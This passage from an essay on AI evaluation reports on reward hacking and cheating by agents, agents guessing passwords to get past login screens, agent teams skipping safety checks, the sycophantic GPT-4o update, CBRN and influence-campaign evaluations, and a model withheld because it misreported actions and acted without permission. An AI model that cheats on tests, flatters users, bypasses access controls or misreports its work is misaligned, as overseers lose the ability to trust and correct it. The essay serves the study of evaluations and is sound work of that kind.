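The small differences near the top may not mean much, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it would matter to a company choosing an agent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the field.

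Cheating rates on other tests vary too much for a single figure to summarize them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects several. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. On another programming benchmark, an AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from looking up a known answer.

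One reason for the variation is task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of agents that use tools, found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The researchers suggest that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, Gray Swan's rates may understate what the same agents do when they are stuck. The study also found that simple changes to make the test environments harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of nearly 88%, without lowering the success rate.

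Whether an agent misbehaves can depend even more on the situation than on the model. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, but did not give them a password. Every released Claude model in the test tried to get login details in every run, for instance by guessing common passwords, when it should presumably have told the user that it needed one. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the login screen. Some tasks in its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Employees rarely give an agent a locked computer without a password, so behaviour that appears in every run of this test might hardly ever show up in everyday monitoring.

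### When nobody checks the whole

An agent that reliably does a simple check when working alone may skip it when working in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. The instructions set two goals for the program: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

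The goals conflict by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and the program must treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, so the average cost per patient is at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching sepsis, which, according to their instructions, is always fatal when missed.

Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not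 have predicted either result from tests of single agents or from the other result.

The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that someone else has called an ambulance. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix the problem if they did notice. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all the models. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about 4 points. This explanation fit the news task less well.

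Running a program once to see whom it would send home is much easier than writing it. The agents could do this check, but none of them was assigned to do it. Asking them to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

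The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital might weigh costs and missed cases differently. It also uses goals that are impossible to meet together, which real projects don't usually have. When agents wrote consulting proposals instead, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, but most of the other models showed smaller ones.

Failures can also spread between agents working in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

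The rule of three doesn't apply when agents can influence one another. A tester who watches 1,000 agents work separately and sees no cheating can't conclude much about 1,000 agents that read one another's work, because one rare failure could set off hundreds more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had shared a message board.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example of a simple failure at large scale is a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. In ordinary conversations, the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

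OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. Before the launch, the company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that dealt mainly with serious misuse and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experts talked with the model to see how it behaved. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users of the old version.

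The automated results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the good results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial probably made things worse, because people often enjoy flattery, so a model may score higher with users as it becomes more sycophantic. The training had a similar flaw. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

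OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try new versions before launch. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good.

GPT-4o's evaluations lacked an easy test in which a user proposes a bad idea and the tester checks whether the model says it is bad. Harder questions would not have caught the model's failure to object to reckless plans, because it could presumably already recognize that they were reckless.

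### Telling a curiosity from a hazard

Many simple failures do no harm, such as a chatbot miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". If developers tried to fix every such mistake, they would have less time for the dangerous ones. To help tell the two apart, they can ask how often the situation will arise in real use, how bad the result would be, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether it could be undone.

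| Failure | Exposure | Severity | Detectability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting the letters in a word | Common | Trivial | The user can check at once | Complete |
| Missing a change between two heart traces | Rare, unless a clinic relies on the model | Possibly fatal | Low if nobody else looks | Often none |
| Praising a user's bad plan | Very common | Usually small, sometimes grave | Low, because the user is pleased | Depends on the plan |
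| Deleting another team's file | Occasional | Days of lost work | High, but perhaps too late | Complete if there is a backup |

A harmless weakness can become dangerous when people find a new use for a model. Mixing up the order of two events does no harm in a quiz, but it could be dangerous in a hospital that uses a model to work out which of two drugs a patient took last. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare one of their visual tasks to spotting differences between heart traces. Neither study tested models in a hospital, so these examples are reasons to test a model there before relying on it, not evidence that patients are in danger.

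The answers also depend on the safeguards around the model. Suppose an agent takes 10 million actions a day and tries to delete something important once in every million, or ten times a day. If a permission check blocks nine of those attempts, one deletion a day gets through, and if the company keeps good backups, it loses only the time it takes to restore the file. The model is equally unreliable with or without these safeguards. A separate safeguard blocked several of the actions that Anthropic describes in the system card for Fable 5.1, including the request made in the employee's name.

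Reports from users suggest that most AI agent failures are negligible or minor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, sorted by a language model. It rates 40.7% of the failures as negligible and 38.1% as minor. Another 17.1% took considerable effort to fix, and 3.4%, or 121 cases, did severe or irreversible harm.

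These shares are not failure rates, because nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well. People may be more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, which would make the severe share too high. But they can post only about failures they notice, so an agent that invents a figure in a report may never draw a complaint. The collection is therefore least informative about failures that are hard to detect, which do damage for the longest time.

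Evaluators still need hard tests. Helping someone make a weapon is difficult, and a model's failure on a letter-counting test is not evidence of whether it could do so. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* results suggest that harder tasks also bring out some simple failures.

A better test of an agent might therefore combine a difficult job with a simple rule. Testers could choose a rule against a mistake that would be severe, hard to notice and impossible to undo, such as deleting the only copy of something or falsely claiming that someone has consented. They could give the agent work that it may be unable to finish without breaking the rule, and run the test thousands of times, including with teams of agents. Nearly every run would probably end well, so the test would be of little use for ranking the leading models. But a company about to give an agent access to its files would learn more from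 the few runs that ended badly than from a ranking.

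## How scores become claims about risk

Developers need an argument to get from a test score to a claim that a model is safe or dangerous. The simplest arguments compare how hard the test is with how hard it would be to cause the harm.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Suppose causing a harm requires more of an ability than passing a test does. A model that fails the test can't cause the harm, just as a learner who can't steer around an empty car park can't drive home on an unlit road in the rain. Passing is only weak evidence that a model can cause the harm, since many learners who can manage the car park would still crash on that road.

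If a test requires more of an ability than the harm does, passing shows that a model has enough of that ability for the harm, but failing doesn't show that it has too little. A learner who can drive a rally stage in the dark has the skill to drive home, but so do many people who would fail the stage.

Real tests are noisy, so a result only makes one answer more likely. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model can do the bottleneck step of a weapons project. On the easier test, a model that can do the step passes 95% of the time and a model that can't passes 40% of the time. On the harder test, the figures are 40% and 5%. The table shows how likely it is, after each result, that the model can do the step.

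| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test easier than the harm | 70% | 8% |
| Test harder than the harm | 89% | 39% |

Righetti asked for harder tests to get evidence strong enough to justify pausing development, which requires a test that can show a model is dangerous. A developer who wants to reassure people needs an easier test, because failing an extremely hard one is very little evidence that a model is safe.

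All of this assumes that the test and the harm require the same ability. If they don't, a failure may not be reassuring. Anthropic has used a test in which a model designs pieces of DNA that would assemble into a virus and also get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for only one virus out of ten, and even "low concern" requires all ten. Failing this test may not show that a model is safe, even though designing the DNA is only one step in making a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grader may reject designs that could work and accept some that would not, so a model can fail with a workable design. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

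A pass can mislead in the same way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. People with little scientific training planned attacks on paper, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. In 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, experts judged that the model taught as well as an experienced instructor with a doctorate. But the model improved people's plans enough to meet the study's standard only in the radiological field, perhaps because a search engine already supplied most of what the planners could use in chemistry. Someone who looked only at the experts' ratings would have thought the model equally dangerous in both fields.

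### What critics found in developers' reports

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biology evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on the usual public benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". By June 2025, models already scored high on nearly all of these benchmarks.

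Part of the ambiguity comes from questions that test something an attacker doesn't need. One benchmark tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, but Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. Another often resembled a science quiz. Ho and Berg gave more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test because it targets practical know-how, but they were still reluctant to infer uplift from it. The laboratory trial that began the same month gave some support to their caution.

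Outsiders could learn even less from the developers' private tests. In one trial of weapons planning, people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%, and the company did not publish the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg could find nothing published by four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) about whether they ran such tests.

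Other critics of the 2025 reports objected that developers published scores and conclusions with almost nothing to connect them. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to the ceiling on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. Kane's procedure requires a list of the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the claim, and these reports left that list out.

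These critics also argued that developers were not trying hard enough to get good performance out of their models. After Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, outside researchers repeated them with better methods, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, as Meta had concluded, but Meta's test results were no evidence for that. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

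### The case for caution and its costs

Developers can reply that a test doesn't have to be accurate if it errs on the safe side. Ho and Berg accept a version of this argument. They did not think the evaluations were strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections anyway. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, when it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

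Caution causes false alarms. Anthropic writes that the filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity requests "out of an abundance of caution". In a hypothetical example, a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous, the filter stops 99 of them and about 100,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if the model can help cause a catastrophe, but otherwise the blocked users get no benefit from it.

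Another drawback of a cautious test is that it becomes uninformative once models pass it. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Claude models had already overtaken the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which no longer ranks Anthropic's models reliably. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 with the old version of the test software (0.59 against 0.56) but lower with an updated version (0.55 against 0.59).

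Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's tests of whether models can automate AI research, so the company did not run the tests on Mythos 5.1. It now relies mainly on the experience of staff who work with the model, and they find that it can't yet replace them. The company also tracks whether AI has doubled the pace of its research.

Caution also fails if the test measures the wrong ability, as in the earlier example, where a knowledge test missed a large gain in execution.

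### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's policy separates two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, and treats the model as if it has. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model has not reached CB-2.

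The automated tests did not rule out CB-2. In one, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a numerical score, but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology have taken the same test. Mythos 5.1 did better than 90% of them at prediction, and Anthropic concludes that it matches the top performers. The company calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a pass doesn't prove the model is dangerous, though a failure would have been reassuring.

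The decision therefore depended mostly on expert judgement. Specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

The reviewers found that the model seldom had new ideas and told users not to worry about real obstacles until they challenged it. Some of the yields and doses it supplied were guesses. People who knew the field often caught these errors, but others included them in their plans. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because users still need an expert if only an expert can catch the model's mistakes.

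One exercise, however, suggests that a model can partly replace a specialist. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the expert teams' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise, although the experts kept a modest edge. The exercise is weak evidence about weapons because it involved only five teams and a defensive task on paper, but it is relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing a specialist.

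*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the support for that judgement limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment. The reviewers also estimate that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model for the RNA task, so the model might do better with a larger budget.

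The experts also mostly used an earlier version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. Both problems could make the model look less capable than it is. Underestimating the model is the more dangerous error when a judgement rests on what it failed to do.

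### An inconclusive result on influence campaigns

Anthropic also has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2, the higher one, if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

In Anthropic's test, the model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. In one scenario it tries to discourage voters from supporting a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions within a country. The simulation bans some of the model's accounts and limits how often it can post. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from previous bests of 24 and 26. These scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the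 result inconclusive because the scores were near the maximum the test could measure and because Claude models had played the people the campaign was meant to influence.

Anthropic has a point about the simulated targets. Only tests with real people can show whether a person comes to trust a model or still holds a new belief a month later. In the trial of medical advice, simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. But real people might be either harder or easier to manipulate than simulated ones.

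The company was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached either CB-1 or Tier 2. It treated the model as if it had reached CB-1, but left the Tier 2 question open while it improved its safeguards and built a better test. When a score is inconclusive, the developer's default assumption matters a lot. It may matter less in this case, because the fully trained models refused to take part in either campaign.

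### When a bad score stops a release

Evaluations can determine what a company does even when nobody can convert the scores into a probability of harm. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its launch because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to release it.

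Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model misreported some of its actions, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models instead.

OpenAI seems to have based this decision at least partly on a comparison with the previous model. Such a comparison can show a company that a model has become less honest without requiring it to estimate how much harm the dishonesty would do, which is the hardest part of the argument. But it also makes the previous model the standard. If that model was already too risky, a new one could match it and still be too risky.

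The test results may not be the only reason OpenAI cancelled the release. The company had tightened its alignment thresholds after the attack on Hugging Face, so a real incident may have made it less willing to accept a poor result. One cancelled release also doesn't show how often developers release models despite bad signs, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

### What forecasters expected and how they updated

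If experts have to judge how much harm a score implies, it helps to know how good their judgement is. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a rare check of this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The table shows the median predictions.

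| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters were too optimistic about what novices could do and expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and predicting how beginners will cope is a different skill from judging a model's advice. But the result is a reason not to treat a specialist's estimate of uplift as a measurement.

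Survey respondents also estimated how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change seems reasonable, since the trial did not rule out a moderate benefit from AI and tested models that would soon be out of date.

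The respondents did think a different result would matter. They considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The respondents apparently saw laboratory skill as one of several barriers, so they expected risk to rise less than skill.

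Nobody can check these risk estimates soon. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, that will fit an estimate of 0.1% almost as well as an estimate of 1%. Parry and colleagues report that the estimates moved much closer together in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen the result and one another's forecasts. Some of the agreement may come from copying, so it is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had worked alone.

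The predictions for later trials are easier to check. The median respondent expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial once with current models could show whether the forecasters had overcorrected.

### Starting from the harm

Under several proposals, evaluators would first describe the harm and then work out what they would need to measure. Usually, they build a test first and then ask what its scores mean.

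*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes possible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, skills, materials and staff. An AI model may add some of the missing rungs. Advice on enriching uranium does little for someone with no uranium, but it might help a state with a civilian nuclear programme.

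Evaluators would therefore report who the actor is, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model eases and which obstacles remain. The proposal assumes that evaluators can identify the obstacles in advance and tell which ones matter. It includes no way to score the steps, so nobody can yet check it against outcomes. It is probably most useful for exposing gaps in other evaluations.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants plan attacks, then asked experts to rate each stage of the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The experts didn't know who had used the model. One group had the model from the start, a second got it only to revise plans they had written without it, and a third never had it. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

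The study set its rule for "material uplift" before data collection. On at least one measure, the difference had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and cover at least a tenth of the scale, such as 10 percentage points in the estimated chance of success. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat of the study the model no longer crossed the threshold.

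A rule fixed in advance stops a developer from explaining away an unwelcome result. But Amazon's threshold is hard to meet, so meeting it is stronger evidence than missing it. The study had about 45 people per group and had to correct for many comparisons, so it could easily miss a modest improvement in the biological plans. The biological part also excluded anyone with a completed biology degree, so its participants had less training than the people in Anthropic's CB-1 definition. A result below Amazon's threshold therefore would not show that a model falls short of CB-1.

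The method assumes that experts can tell from a written plan whether it would work. Gupta and colleagues call this their most fundamental limitation, because no one can ethically carry out the plans to check. They used records of past attempts to set how likely a plan must be to succeed before it counts as reliable, but this does not check the experts' ratings of these plans.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each has its own thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's threshold for hacking describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much extra harm to expect. A model could cross one and not the other. They propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each type of attack,

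expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all types of attack.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed and each success causes $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the total becomes $400 million, so the model adds $300 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If limiting access to vetted users reduced the added harm to a tenth of what public access would cause, the model would add $30 million.

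Analysts estimate P, the probability that an attack succeeds, by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, so errors compound. If an attack has five stages and an analyst overestimates the chance of each by 20%, the final figure is about 2.5 times too high.

Evaluators use test scores to estimate these chances. Anterola and colleagues build on a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, in which evaluators choose benchmark scores as indicators of capability and link them to the numbers in the risk model. They can make this link through structured expert elicitation. For example, experts might see that a model completes 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in. Each expert would separately estimate how likely a criminal using the model would be to get into a real company, and then they would discuss their reasons and revise their estimates.

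This assumes that the benchmark measures what limits the attacker and that experts know how a score translates into success. The forecasting survey comes closest to testing the second assumption, and its results are discouraging. Although the virologists knew the trial's design, their median prediction for novices with AI was nearly eight times the actual rate.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are far from a finished standard. The numbers in their hacking model are illustrative guesses. They propose no threshold for biology because the evidence is too thin. For AI systems that automate AI research, they don't model harm and instead suggest watching for a model that breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress. Such a break is easier to measure than harm, but relying on it assumes that faster progress gives enough warning of any harm that might follow.

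Hacking is the most promising field for checking such estimates against outcomes, because attacks are common enough to count. But the estimate of worldwide damage that Anterola and colleagues use is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added $50 billion a year, the increase would be too small to detect given that uncertainty.
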